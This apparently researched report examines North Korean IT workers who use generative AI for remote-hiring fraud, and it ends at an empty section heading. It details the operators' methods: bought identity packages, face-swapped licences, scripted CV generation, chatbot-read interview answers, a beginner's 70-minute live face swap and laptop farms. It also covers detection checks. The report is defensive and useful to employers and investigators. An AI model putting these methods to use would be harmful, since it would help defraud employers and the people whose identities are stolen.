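# AI-assisted identity fraud in remote hiring and contracting: the evidence

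## How fraudulent remote hiring works, and where the evidence comes from

Fraudulent remote hiring means getting a remote job or contract under a false identity. The person hired often does real work. Individuals and criminal groups commit this fraud for their own profit, but the best-documented case is the North Korean government's IT worker scheme, which places North Koreans in remote technical jobs abroad and takes most of what they earn. Since about 2023, these workers have also used generative AI, software that produces text, images or video on request, to invent applicants, answer interview questions and do the job.

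In the typical case investigators describe, an American company advertises for a remote software developer. A North Korean programmer on a team in Shenyang, China, applies under a persona, which is an invented or stolen identity with a name, photograph, work history and online profiles. The programmer uses a large language model, an AI system trained on text that writes, translates, codes and answers questions, to tailor the CV to the advertisement. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme*, a case study from February 2025, describes ChatGPT account holders who tailored CVs this way and also invented other people to act as referees.

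On the video call, the worker may read out answers the model writes. Some workers use a face swap, software that replaces one face with another in a photograph or live video. Others send a stand-in, a real person whom some teams call a caller, to attend in place of the one who will do the work. The company makes an offer and ships a laptop to the persona's address, where a facilitator receives it. A facilitator is anyone outside the core team who lends the scheme an identity, address, bank account or face, knowingly or not. This facilitator keeps the laptop running at home, perhaps beside several others in what investigators call a laptop farm, and the worker controls it from China. The wages go into a third party's bank account, and that person keeps a fee and forwards the rest abroad. The United States and ten allied governments describe this payment route in the FBI's *Alert to Countries,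 Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026).

The deception has to hold at five stages, each of which an employer checks differently: identity, interview, location, work and access. The persona must pass a background check, and somebody must pass the interview. The laptop must appear to be where the persona lives, and somebody must produce acceptable work week after week. Meanwhile, the worker has insider access, meaning the employer has let them into its accounts, code and systems. That access creates an opportunity for exfiltration, which means copying an organisation's data to a place it does not control.

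Government analysts divide the process differently. In the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), eleven governments distinguish three phases: establishing a persona, applying for work and receiving the funds. (DPRK is the abbreviation of North Korea's official name.) The governments focus on the money, so the months a worker spends inside the employer's network fall between the second and third phases.

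### The North Korean scheme

North Korea's scheme dates from around 2014. In early 2015 the state broke up its Korea Computer Center and moved many of the staff into the 313 General Bureau, part of the department that oversees its missile and nuclear weapons work. In 2018 the United States sanctioned Yanbian Silverstar, a nominally Chinese technology firm managed by North Koreans. The firm had created a Russian front company to get round identity requirements on freelance job sites. A United Nations panel of experts first reported on the workers in 2019. This early history comes partly from the US State Department, Treasury and FBI's *Guidance on the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2022), the first detailed public warning to employers.

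The workers described in that guidance were mostly freelancers who bid for small contracts through borrowed accounts and preferred text chat to video. As remote work spread after 2020, they could also get salaried jobs. The agencies advised employers to hold video interviews and to require drug tests and fingerprint log-ins. By October 2026, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), workers were paying Americans to appear on camera, take urine tests and submit fingerprints on their behalf. The scheme has thus adapted to the checks that the first guidance recommended. It has also spread beyond software into healthcare and sales, according to The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026). In the same month as the FBI's notice, the US Justice Department announced action against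 schemes that had affected more than 70 American companies, according to The Korea Herald's *US clamps down on N. Korean IT worker schemes* (2026).

No single agency runs the workers. Ministries and party offices each send out teams under front companies, and most of these parent bodies have some part in the weapons programme. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team identified these among others:

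| Parent body | Its other business | Worker companies and where they have operated |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions Industry Department (313 General Bureau) | Missile and nuclear weapons development | Yanbian Silverstar (China), Volasys Silver Star (Russia) and the largest number of others |
| Ministry of Atomic Energy Industry | Day-to-day running of the nuclear weapons programme | Korea Mangyongdae Computer Technology Corporation (Shenyang and Dandong, China) |
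| Ministry of National Defense (Bureaus 53 and 61) | Arms sales | Chonsurim (Laos); Chinyong (Russia, Laos and China, formerly Dubai) |
| Office 39 of the ruling party | Foreign currency for the leadership | Kyonghung (Dandong, China) |

Perhaps one to two thousand of the workers were outside North Korea in early 2025, most of them in China, with smaller groups in Russia, Laos and several African countries. The number of host countries has probably fallen, partly because North Korea now bases more teams at home, in Pyongyang, Sinuiju and Rason, where Chinese and Russian telecommunications companies have improved the internet connection. Teams in North Korea earn about as much as those overseas but rely more on foreign facilitators to find jobs and transfer their pay.

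Each team has a manager who supplies the identity documents and payment accounts and is responsible for a monthly quota, usually at least $10,000 a worker. When the US Treasury sanctioned Kim Ki Hyok in October 2026, it said he led a delegation in Russia, supervised the workers and made sure they met their earnings targets (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). The FBI estimates that the North Korean government receives 85 to 90 per cent of the revenue. Researchers at the security firm DTEX found that $1.97 million in payments between December 2025 and February 2026 went directly through Korea Ryonbong General Corp, a sanctioned defence company, according to SC Media's *North Korea’s IT worker scheme funds Russia’s war effort, report finds* (2026). The US State Department, Treasury and FBI noted constant surveillance and excessive hours among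 North Koreans working abroad, and judged that some cases amount to forced labour.

Paying a worker is unlawful because of these ties to the weapons programme. UN Security Council Resolution 2375, of 2017, bars member states from granting North Koreans work permits without a UN committee's approval. Resolution 2397, of the same year, required states to send home all North Koreans earning income on their territory by 22 December 2019. Earlier resolutions froze the parent bodies' assets. Under US law, a person who wilfully breaks the sanctions faces up to 20 years in prison. The law firm Baker McKenzie warns that an employer who never knew may also be liable, but prosecutors have pursued the people who run the schemes. In *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud*, Fisch, Junck and colleagues counted more than 40 individuals whom the Justice Department had charged by mid-2026, and no enforcement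 action against a deceived employer.

### Three things it is not

The IT worker scheme deceives employers, but North Korean operators also target job seekers. In the campaign that researchers call Contagious Interview, they pose as recruiters, invite software developers to an interview and persuade them to install a coding exercise that contains malware. Woollacott (2026), in *Freelance tech pros beware*, reported a new round that September, in which attackers used fake recruitment tests to infect freelancers' devices in order to steal cryptocurrency.

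The names in use do not clearly separate fraudulent job applicants from fake employers. Palo Alto Networks, an American security firm, identified both activities in November 2023 and called the fraudulent applicants Wagemole. Microsoft calls overlapping worker activity Jasper Sleet, and CrowdStrike calls it Famous Chollima. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) describes Wagemole in one passage as workers who apply for jobs with AI-made identities and in another as a campaign that includes fake job advertisements. *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), published by the North Korea research site 38 North, objects to the wider habit of treating the workers as an extension of state hacking. It leaves open whether they mainly earn wages and only occasionally steal, or whether the two missions have merged. The objection is fair, and the answer matters to employers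 because a worker who wants to keep drawing a salary behaves differently from one who came to steal.

Employees who secretly hold two or three remote jobs are the second group that can be mistaken for fraudulent hires. North Korean workers also hold several jobs at once, and both groups may show similar odd hours and uneven output on a company's network. But ordinary employees with several jobs work under their real names, in the country they stated, and their misconduct is a breach of contract. The FBI concedes that the signs of a North Korean worker overlap heavily with legitimate remote employment, and that aggressive screening could harm honest staff.

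An applicant who has a language model polish a CV is even further from identity fraud, because the person exists and will do the work. But AI has made these applicants harder to tell from fraudulent ones. Clumsy language used to be a warning sign, and the governments behind the July 2026 alert now caution that language models can produce convincing profiles in a second language. The cases differ in whether the person hired is the person named. An applicant who invents past jobs under a real name commits a lesser kind of fraud.

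### Where the evidence comes from

Court records are the firmest evidence but the slowest to appear. Nextgov's *US unveils multiple operations to shutter North Korean IT worker schemes* (2025) describes an indictment covering conduct from 2021 to October 2024; the arrest came in June 2025. Two American facilitators in the same scheme were sentenced in April 2026, according to the US Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Facts from the scheme's first year took about five years to become settled. An indictment alone is only an accusation. American courts mostly try the facilitators within their reach, so court files contain far more about laptops in New Jersey than about the teams in China.

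Governments publish faster, but readers have to take more on trust. The UN panel of experts ended in April 2024 after a Russian veto, and eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) that October to do its work (Global Sanctions, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*, 2026). The team claims high confidence in its findings and says it checked them against multiple sources, but many of its footnotes cite only "MSMT Participating State information". Neither China nor Russia, where most of the overseas workers live, takes part. 38 North finds the account of the money the weakest part because it describes many separate laundering cases without showing how they connect.

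Only AI companies can see the requests that workers type. OpenAI's investigators could watch the same people draft a CV, prepare for an interview, write code after apparently getting the job and ask for excuses to avoid video calls. They could not see whether employers believed any of it, and in a second case study from June 2025, also titled *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), the company stated that it could not independently assess whether the operations had succeeded. Account bans also catch only people who use that company's service. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, called such reports a brief window and expected malicious users to run models on their own machines within a year. Because a model on a private computer has no account to ban, ban figures cannot be used to count how many have done so.

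Security firms investigate intrusions at employers, so their case files cover the work and access stages that AI companies miss. Google's Mandiant, for example, found one worker operating at least twelve personas across Europe and the United States. But these firms sell protection against the threat they measure, and their clients are companies that could afford to hire them. Their totals also cannot be added together, because each firm defines the group differently and two firms may be counting the same worker.

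Undercover work and leaks give the closest view of how these schemes operate. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the American security firm Nisos infiltrated a North Korean cell that relied on AI in interviews and on a US laptop farm. Leaked chat logs and transactions from a North Korean payment server supported DTEX's account of the money. These sources show how people divide the work and what they say to one another when they think no one is watching. But each covers only one team or one server, and the FBI describes dozens of teams, so other teams may work differently.

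Surveys of recruiters and managers cover many companies, but they record what respondents believe. A manager may mistake a nervous applicant for an impostor, and respondents at a company that failed to detect an impostor will say in good faith that they have never encountered one.

### Attribution

Attribution is a judgement, made with a stated level of confidence, that a particular person or group is behind an activity. Investigators base it on traces such as reused documents, shared payment accounts, network addresses and working habits, which they compare with traces from earlier cases where they know the culprit.

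In both case studies, OpenAI wrote that it could not determine the actors' locations or nationalities, only that their behaviour was consistent with what others had publicly attributed to North Korea. Locations were hard to establish in the February case because the users connected through virtual private networks, which hide where a connection starts, and their internet phone numbers mostly appeared to be American. By June, OpenAI also saw two kinds of user, a core group and people who seemed to be its contractors, some of them apparently in Africa. A contractor who fills in application forms for a North Korean team may not be North Korean or know who is paying. The FBI reports that employers face the same difficulty, because teams now hire freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or nearby countries, to apply, interview and even do the whole job.

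The bureau says North Korea is the only country its investigations have found organising this kind of fraud at state level. That is good reason to suspect North Korea when a well-organised team uses many personas and a laptop farm, but weak reason when there is only a single dubious applicant, who could as easily be acting alone.

Several sources name North Korea, but their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they may draw in part on the same few investigations. OpenAI matched its users against patterns that Microsoft and Google had published, and Google's Mandiant was among the firms that gave information to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of governments. Court cases and leaked payment records are stronger evidence because they tie particular workers to particular North Korean employers.

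## False identities and job applications made with AI

Much of the evidence linking one worker to another comes from files that workers left behind while inventing applicants. In October 2024, Microsoft's analysts found a public online repository of photographs of suspected North Korean workers, some of them retouched with AI. According to Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (2025), the repository also held CVs, email accounts, guides to identity theft and to bidding on freelance sites, and a sheet recording work done and payments received. Such files, along with the requests AI companies saw from their users, let investigators trace an applicant from a name to a submitted form.

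### Choosing an identity

A team either makes up a person or uses a real person's stolen or rented details, including a name, national identification number and date of birth. An invented person may be enough for a freelance site. A real identity is much more useful for a salaried job in the United States, which usually involves a background check, because the check finds a real record.

Real people's identities are cheap to buy. *People, Process, Personas* (Nisos, 2026) reports that the cell Nisos infiltrated bought identity packages and ready-made accounts from brokers for $20 to $200 an item. The operatives checked that the details were valid, then usually opened new email and LinkedIn accounts in the victim's name. Some victims had themselves published the details a thief needs. Okta, an American company that sells log-in and identity software, tracked an applicant it calls EM and found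 a Facebook photograph of a man holding up his identity document. EM's document was almost identical except for the photograph and signature.

When a team uses a real person's identity, investigators describe ordinary theft or purchase, with little sign of AI. AI plays a larger role when the team invents a person. CrowdStrike found that workers had used generative AI to help forge thousands of synthetic identities, according to Fortune (2025).

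### Names, photographs and documents

An invented applicant needs a name that suits the country he claims to come from. In March 2026 Microsoft reported that the workers it calls Jasper Sleet had asked AI platforms for lists of culturally appropriate names and matching email address formats. It gives as examples requests for 100 Greek names and for ways to build an address from the name Jane Doe. Teams were already fitting names to markets in other ways. The security firm Group-IB (2026) found a library of ready-made replies to job adverts that used the names Sergei, David, Michael, Yilizati and Alejandro, and thinks the operators chose each name to suit the employer's region. A model therefore probably saves operators a few minutes per persona and helps them avoid some names that would sound odd to a native speaker.

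Altering a photograph once required skill with editing software. Group-IB found traces of Adobe Photoshop in the portrait attached to one developer account, and also found an earlier picture that looked closer to an unedited original. In October 2023 the account's owner claimed to be a developer from Buenos Aires. By May 2024 the owner had a new name and claimed to be from Texas, with largely the same technical skills.

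Microsoft saw Jasper Sleet workers use an AI application called Faceswap to insert their own faces into stolen identity documents and make polished headshots for CVs. In some cases they used the same AI-made headshot, with slight variations, for several personas, which gave investigators a way to connect the personas.

A face swap solves a problem with stolen driving licences. The name and number will pass a database check, but the photograph shows the victim rather than the person the interviewer will meet. The cell that Nisos studied had the same problem with licences that it appears to have obtained by fraud from state motor vehicle offices. Its operatives altered the photographs to match whoever would attend the interview or take the drug test.

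The July 2026 alert from IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, lists forged identification documents among the typical methods. Investigators have seldom been able to say which program made a given forgery, but two researchers, Eldritch and García, could in 2026. They set up a fake cryptocurrency company, hired three suspected North Korean developers and asked them for identification. One, who said he lived in Texas, sent a California driving licence. The file's metadata showed that Google Gemini had processed the image, which also carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools embed in pictures. In *Smile, You’re on Camera. Part 2*, the researchers said they thought the forgery almost trivial to detect. Another developer sent a photograph of a stranger's New York licence, which appeared to be genuine. Because the researchers were playing a careless employer, their experiment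 cannot show whether the Gemini licence would have got past a careful one.

Forgeries far cruder than that have accompanied successful applications. The security firm Huntress investigated three healthcare workers at an Australian client, who were posing as Chinese nationals, and found documents in two of their accounts. The two passports had issue dates one day apart and were photographed within eight minutes of each other on the same model of phone. Both electricity bills seemed to come from a cheap online template and contained misspelt words and links to an Arizona power company. Huntress' *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers* concludes that one person probably made both sets, apparently to prove identity and address when the workers started their jobs. Huntress found no trace of AI in the documents.

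### Careers, profiles and referees

An employer who looks up a developer expects to find earlier jobs, code and colleagues. Fraud teams used to supply this history by reusing material. Group-IB found that operators kept a shared pool of projects, CVs and web pages and attached new biographies to them. This saved labour but produced contradictions. For example, one developer was listed as living in Serbia on some pages and in the Philippines on others, with different phone numbers and past jobs.

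Microsoft reports that workers now also fill fake developer portfolios with AI-generated content. Amazon security executive CJ Moses described how applicants use AI to make false work histories harder to spot (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*). Amazon's count of attempts by suspected North Korean operatives roughly doubled in a year. The count includes only applicants Amazon recognised, so better detection may explain part of the rise.

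Some of the most convincing profiles relied little on AI. EM's account on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, showed thousands of contributions dating back to 2011. Okta found that the earliest was actually made in December 2024 and that EM had falsified most of the dates. An applicant Okta calls JJ told recruiters for almost two years that he had no LinkedIn profile. In September 2025 he began sending them a real one, which belonged to a stranger with nearly 200 connections and genuine endorsements, and he changed his persona's name to match. If a recruiter checked, the stranger's former employer could truthfully confirm that someone of that name had worked there.

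Okta's analysts judged several of EM's pictures to be AI-generated, partly by eye and partly with online detection tools, which gave mixed to high confidence. None resembled the photograph in his forged documents. Yet a company hired him and welcomed him on LinkedIn with a portrait that the analysts considered even more obviously artificial than the rest. The company could have compared that portrait with his identity document, but either no one did or no one objected to the difference.

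Referees are the easiest part of a false application to invent, because many employers contact them only by email. Users banned by OpenAI had used ChatGPT to create false referees, who also recommended the applicants for jobs. In the cell that Nisos watched, the operatives' personas vouched for one another, and some served as emergency contacts for several candidates. The operatives also built a website for a non-existent company that could confirm false employment, although Nisos never saw them use it. All of this can be done without a language model, but a model helps by writing letters from a manager and a colleague in good enough English for every new applicant.

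### What the banned accounts asked ChatGPT for

OpenAI's two case studies are the most direct record of how such a team uses a model. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned dozens of accounts whose users had asked for tailored CVs, references, cover letters and online job profiles, and for social media posts to recruit facilitators. OpenAI traced some of this content to LinkedIn but had limited information about where the rest went.

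The pattern had changed by the time OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* in June 2025. Earlier, people had used the model manually to generate personas, often Americans with invented jobs at prominent companies. Now some users "attempted some degree of automated generation". They combined a job description, a template of skills and a persona's profile, and ran scripts that called the model repeatedly to produce CVs with consistent work histories, education and references. OpenAI did not publish a count of the resulting CVs.

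Even a partly successful script would increase a team's output, because the number of applications written would no longer depend on how many hours people spend typing requests. Somebody would still have to answer the recruiters who reply. The script can also reduce the contradictions that exposed older personas, if the team gives it the same profile each time.

In June, OpenAI distinguished the core operators from apparent contractors. It inferred this division from their requests and described it as likely. The core operators ran the CV automation and sought information about building tools to manage and track applications. They also generated text that resembled job postings for contractors in several parts of the world, and text to recruit Americans who would receive laptops. The apparent contractors used ChatGPT to complete application tasks and to write what appeared to be messages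 to the core operators, asking about their pay and the personas they were supposed to use. The questions about pay are good evidence of an employment relationship, because a core operator would have little reason to ask them.

OpenAI could not assess how well any of this worked, and in February it said that it saw only a small part of the activity. A CV in a chat log may never have reached an employer, and an employer who rejected it would have no reason to tell OpenAI. OpenAI also concluded, in its own favour, that the operators' use of AI at every step had exposed each step to its investigators.

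### Matching the advert and keeping track

According to Microsoft, Jasper Sleet workers used AI platforms to extract and summarise the required skills from job postings for software roles, then added those skills to a persona. They also looked up the tools and routines common in an industry so that the applicant would seem familiar with it.

*Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (Nisos, 2026) describes an application that Nisos itself received in June 2025 for a post as lead AI architect. The applicant's CV contained a list of programming languages, databases and AI tools that he had almost certainly copied from the advert, and its summary repeated the advert's language about evaluating new AI technologies. Nisos concluded that a chatbot had probably written it. This is weak evidence of fraud on its own, since honest applicants use chatbots too. Nisos found stronger evidence in three online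 CVs under the same name, which listed two universities and largely different employers and were all linked to the addresses of a real man whose identity had probably been stolen.

Teams also tailored replies to clients on freelance sites. The archive that Group-IB examined contained many such replies, sorted by skill or by platform. In some, the applicant claimed to be an exact match and urged the client to look no further. Where the match was weaker, he offered an existing code base that would shorten the project. Other replies discussed the client's technical problem and hardly mentioned the applicant. The archive included prompts asking ChatGPT for more natural English, and Group-IB believes that operators generated the replies there and saved the useful ones. But the files' timestamps go back to 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If the timestamps are right, the team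 wrote its earliest replies some other way and was already storing and reusing good ones before ChatGPT's release.

A team that applies for hundreds of jobs must keep track of what each persona told each recruiter. One small team with 30 fake identities did this with a meeting schedule and a script for each persona, according to leaked files described in CryptoSlate's *ZachXBT exposes North Korean IT workers operating 30 fake identities*. "Henry Zhang", for instance, had a complete backstory and work history. The team's expense sheets also listed AI subscriptions.

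Okta studied the software that larger operations use for this. For Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams*, released in April 2025, its researchers examined which online services certain people had signed in to, after US authorities and trusted third parties had identified those people as North Korean agents. Okta calls many of them facilitators, and it includes people who manage applications for dozens of workers as well as those who host laptops. They used AI services of several kinds:

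- Messaging services that gather many phone, email and chat accounts on one screen, and that transcribe, translate and summarise conversations.
- Services that fill in application forms and track each candidate's progress.
- CV checkers that test a draft against the software employers use to sort applications, and then improve it.
- Practice interviews in which an AI system records the candidate on a webcam and criticises the performance.
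- General chatbots, which they signed in to constantly, and free courses in programming languages.

Okta was more surprised to find them on recruitment platforms built for employers. It suspects that they post fake vacancies there to read genuine applicants' CVs and learn which ones the sorting software prefers.

Okta acknowledges that it could see people log in but not what they did next. It inferred the likely uses from what each service is for. That inference is sound for a form-filling service, which has only one use, but much weaker for a recruitment platform, where a manager could also be hiring. OpenAI's June findings include the core operators' interest in tools for tracking applications, which fits Okta's account well. The two observations are reasonably independent, since OpenAI read requests while Okta watched log-ins. But the job postings that OpenAI saw seemed intended to recruit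 contractors, which would explain an account on a recruitment platform just as well as Okta's theory does. Both explanations could be true.

The clearest figures on volume come from the cell that Nisos infiltrated. Between December 2024 and September 2025, its operatives, who numbered up to 22, sent at least 166,893 applications. Even if all 22 worked throughout, each sent about 28 a day on average, weekends included. Team leads set priorities, CV generators produced tailored CVs, and a shared dashboard recorded the results.

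The applications led to 76 job offers. Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* gives an interview rate of 13 per cent and says that 0.35 per cent of applications led to an offer. The 0.35 per cent must refer to interviews, because 76 offers from 166,893 applications is less than 0.05 per cent, or about one in 2,200. The cell therefore got an interview for about one in every eight applications, but nearly all of those interviews failed to produce an offer. On these numbers, the generated CVs were effective at getting interviews, and the live conversation was the main obstacle.

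It is harder to tell how much of the volume came from AI. People sent applications in bulk before language models existed, and there are no figures from a team that worked by hand to compare with Nisos'.

### The KnowBe4 hire

In July 2024, KnowBe4, an American company that trains employees to recognise security threats, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean worker. Sjouwerman (2024), then the company's chief executive, gave an unusually frank account of how the applicant got through the hiring process in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us*. The case dates from early in the use of AI for this kind of fraud, and KnowBe4 changed that process afterwards.

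The company advertised for a software engineer to join its internal AI team. It collected CVs, interviewed the applicant by video four times and confirmed that he matched the photograph on his application. It ran a background check, which came back clear, verified his references and sent him a Mac.

On 15 July at 9:55 p.m., security software raised an alert about the new employee's account. He was using a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, to download malware. When the security team contacted him, he said he had been following a guide to fix a slow router. He said he was unavailable for a call, then stopped answering. At about 10:20 p.m. the team cut off his machine. KnowBe4 lost no data, partly because it gives new employees very limited access. It shared what it had collected with Mandiant and the FBI to corroborate its findings.

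AI played a modest part in this. The background check came back clear because the identity belonged to a real American. Someone had stolen it, which required no software. The references may have passed because the company was too trusting. Sjouwerman conceded that it might not have vetted them properly, and advised others not to rely on email references alone.

The photograph was a stock picture altered with AI, and KnowBe4 published the original beside the version its recruiters had received. Sjouwerman does not explain why the altered picture resembled the man on the video calls. The most likely explanation is a technique that Microsoft later described, in which workers use AI to put their own faces into more professional-looking settings. If so, KnowBe4's interviewers spent four calls comparing the worker with a picture of his own face. An ordinary photograph of him would also have matched,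 so AI mainly gave him a more professional-looking picture.

The company had one clue before it made the offer, but only recognised it afterwards. The names in the background check were inconsistent. It discovered the fraud only because the man began loading malware as soon as the laptop arrived, which triggered an alert that the security team investigated that evening.

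## AI help, face swaps and hired stand-ins in live interviews

An impostor can pass a video interview without special technology by using a false name and showing his own face. The man KnowBe4 hired probably did this on all four of his calls. A journalist met another such applicant in about 2024, after setting a trap with a start-up founder. *How everything became fake* (Johnson, 2026) describes the applicant, "Harry", as a chatty man of East Asian descent who said he was a mid-career programmer living in Florida. Johnson had concluded that he was a North Korean spy, probably in China.

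A worker can show his own face in the interview if he looks like the persona, speaks its language and can talk about the job. Otherwise, he can read out answers from a language model, change his face or voice with software, or send somebody else.

### Answers from a language model

The simplest form of AI help is for the applicant to type or paste the interviewer's question into a chatbot and read out the reply. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that applicants it had banned appeared to have used its models this way to answer technical questions and behavioural questions about how they had handled situations at work. OpenAI inferred from the requests that interviews were under way, because it could not watch the calls.

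Specialised tools produce answers as the interviewer speaks, so the candidate doesn't have to type. *Smile, You're on Camera* (Eldritch and García, December 2025) describes one found in the browser of a recruiter for a North Korean team, who called himself Aaron or Blaze. García posed as an American developer willing to lend his laptop, but gave Blaze access to a virtual machine on which the researchers could see every click. When Blaze signed in to his Google account and turned on synchronisation, his browser extensions loaded onto the machine. One supplied answers to interview questions in real time, and others filled in job applications and stored prompts for reuse. The researchers could tell that he had the tool, but not how often he used it.

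This help costs a subscription at most, but the applicant still has to understand the question, wait for the answer and deliver it naturally. Bitso, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, recorded an applicant who claimed to be a Colombian named Camilo Andrés Pantoja and kept looking at something to the side of his desk. Bitso's *Interview with the Chollima VIII* attributes this to live AI assistance, but an honest candidate may also look at notes or a second monitor.

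Language causes more trouble than technical questions do. Eldritch and García set up a fake cryptocurrency company in 2026, and one of the developers they hired, "Jack Anderson", struggled with English and repeatedly glanced off-screen. They inferred that he was reading from a live translation tool. At a later team meeting he seemed to panic as his turn to speak approached, and they concluded that the tool had failed. When an actor playing the company's co-founder confronted the team, Jack took longer than a colleague to understand what was happening. He got the job despite his English, but Eldritch and García had been determined to hire him.

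Another applicant, "Lucas Gabriel", said he came from Córdoba in Argentina, but he asked Bitso's recruiter to stay in English because he wanted to practise. She insisted on Spanish. He froze after her first question, asked again for English and then left the call. Bitso's *Final Chapter* suggests he may have been waiting for an automatic translation.

### How a face swap works, and Unit 42's test

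Face swap software finds the eyes, mouth and other landmarks in each frame of webcam video and draws a different face over them. The meeting program then shows the altered video as though it came straight from the camera. This lets one member of a fraud team interview for the same job several times as different people, and lets a worker whose photograph is on an FBI wanted poster hide his face.

In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, tested how hard it was for a beginner to create a live face swap. The researcher had no experience of image manipulation, knew little about deepfakes and used a five-year-old computer with a graphics card bought in late 2020. With free software and advice from an AI search engine, the researcher produced a live face swap in 70 minutes. Each false face required only one AI-generated portrait of a person who does not exist.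 Getting the altered video into the meeting program was the slowest step. The researcher could then switch between several identities, and Unit 42 noted that changing clothes and background might be enough to return as a new candidate. With a little more time and a much more powerful graphics card, the same process produced a sharper and more convincing picture.

Unit 42 headed its account of the test "Zero to Passable", which describes the result fairly. The test showed that equipment and skill are no longer serious obstacles. Unit 42 describes no attempt to fool a recruiter, so the 70-minute test provides little evidence about whether the face would have convinced an attentive interviewer for half an hour.

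The test also showed the technique's weaknesses. Quick head movements produced visible flaws because the software lost track of the face. Sudden changes in light left inconsistencies around the face's edges, and careful viewers could detect a slight delay between lips and speech. When the researcher passed a hand across the face, the software could not redraw the part behind it. Unit 42 considered this the most effective check. It also recommended asking a candidate to turn in profile, and it cited a New York University team led by Govind Mittal, which also suggests asking for exaggerated facial expressions.

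Unit 42 says such movements help people detect fakes "with high accuracy", but gives no percentage. The claim applies to interviewers who ask for the movement and know what to look for. Most interviewers do neither, and they probably perform much worse.

Software can also check the video for deepfakes. The trade news site Biometric Update relays an account by Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, of tools that can do this in interviews and conference calls. An employer considering such a tool needs to know how often it wrongly flags real people. If five of every 1,000 candidates used a face swap and the software wrongly flagged 2 per cent of honest candidates, it would flag about 20 honest people and at most five impostors. Asking candidates to wave a hand is free, and honest candidates can do it in a second.

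### Interviews with a swapped face

The two best-known cases come from Vidoc Security Lab, a start-up that uses AI to find security flaws in code. Both happened in roughly the two months before 11 February 2025, according to Vumetric's *I'm a security expert, and I almost fell for a North Korea-style* (2025).

In Vidoc Security Lab's *Fake Engineer*, the earlier of the two candidates passed a screening call and two coding interviews, where he reasoned well and solved the problems. At the final stage, one of the founders noticed a blurry picture, a delay between speech and video, and an accent that did not match his stated country. She asked where he had gone to school and what time zone his previous team had worked in. His camera froze and he could not restart it. She asked a few more questions about the culture he claimed to have grown up in, then ended the call.

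The later candidate, "Bratislav", said he lived in Serbia and seemed normal to the recruiter who screened him. Then Dawid Moczadło, another founder, joined the technical interview and saw a face that did not resemble the man's LinkedIn photograph but closely resembled Sławomir Mentzen, a Polish politician. The candidate's answers sounded to Moczadło like bullet points read from ChatGPT, so he may have been using both a face swap and a chatbot. Moczadło started recording and asked him to put a hand in front of his face. When the candidate would not, Moczadło ended the call. His recording spread widely after he posted it on LinkedIn (Morse, 2025, *How a failed job interview reveals a troubling new trend*).

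Vidoc's interviewers suspected that the same person had used both faces, because the second candidate seemed more confident, as he would if he already knew the interview format. Unit 42 warned of this tactic. The North Korean connection is less certain. Vidoc says only that the incident could be linked to a North Korean group, though Unit 42 found that the published traces matched known North Korean methods.

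In mid-March 2025, someone claiming to be an unemployed software engineer contacted Bettina Liporazzi, who leads recruitment at the digital studio Make. Fortune (2025) reported her experience as an example of a candidate using a deepfake filter. Unit 42 published one of her screenshots beside another interviewer's to illustrate a pattern it had seen, in which supposedly different candidates used identical virtual backgrounds.

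Two more cases come from the Quetzal Team, Bitso's security researchers. Two candidates for senior engineering posts at a cryptocurrency company had taken the identities of real Mexican engineers, "Mateo" and "Alfredo". The first man's AI filter was so heavy that his mouth stayed shut while he spoke. The second used a subtler one but rocked back and forth and moved his eyebrows a great deal. Both claimed to have studied at Mexican universities, but neither spoke any Spanish. Hackread's *North Korean Hackers Caught on Video Using AI Filters*, published in the second half of 2025, reports that the researchers attributed the men to Famous Chollima. Both men used a virtual private network popular with North Korean workers and connected through American home addresses that belonged to laptop farms, which supports the attribution.

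Other reports give less evidence. Pindrop, an American company that sells protection against voice fraud, interviewed an applicant it calls "Ivan X" for a senior software engineering job it advertised in 2024. A recruiter noticed that his expressions lagged slightly behind his words. Green reports in *When Deepfakes Apply for Jobs* that further analysis found a synthetic face and a cloned voice. ThaiCERT's *AI Security Startup CEO Shares Near-Miss With Deepfake Job Applicant* (February 2026) describes how Jason Rebholz, a security specialist who had studied deepfakes for years, nearly fell for an applicant with a fake LinkedIn profile and an AI-written CV. The report presents the applicant's link to North Korea only as a belief. ESET, a Slovak security firm, has also found North Korean workers using face swaps in live video to look like the people they were impersonating.

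The list contains seven attempts at named or described companies. The recordings by Moczadło and the Quetzal Team are the strongest evidence, because outsiders can examine the faces for themselves. The list includes only attempts that were discovered, because an employer who never noticed a face swap would have nothing to report. The flaws it describes may therefore be those of the least skilled operators.

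The Week's *Deepfakes and impostors* reports a March 2025 survey in which about 17 per cent of American hiring managers said they had met candidates using deepfake technology in video interviews. But a weak connection can also blur a face, freeze the video and delay the sound, and few of those managers will have had a recording examined. The figure is therefore better evidence of how widespread the suspicion has become than of how many candidates swapped their faces.

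### Changed voices

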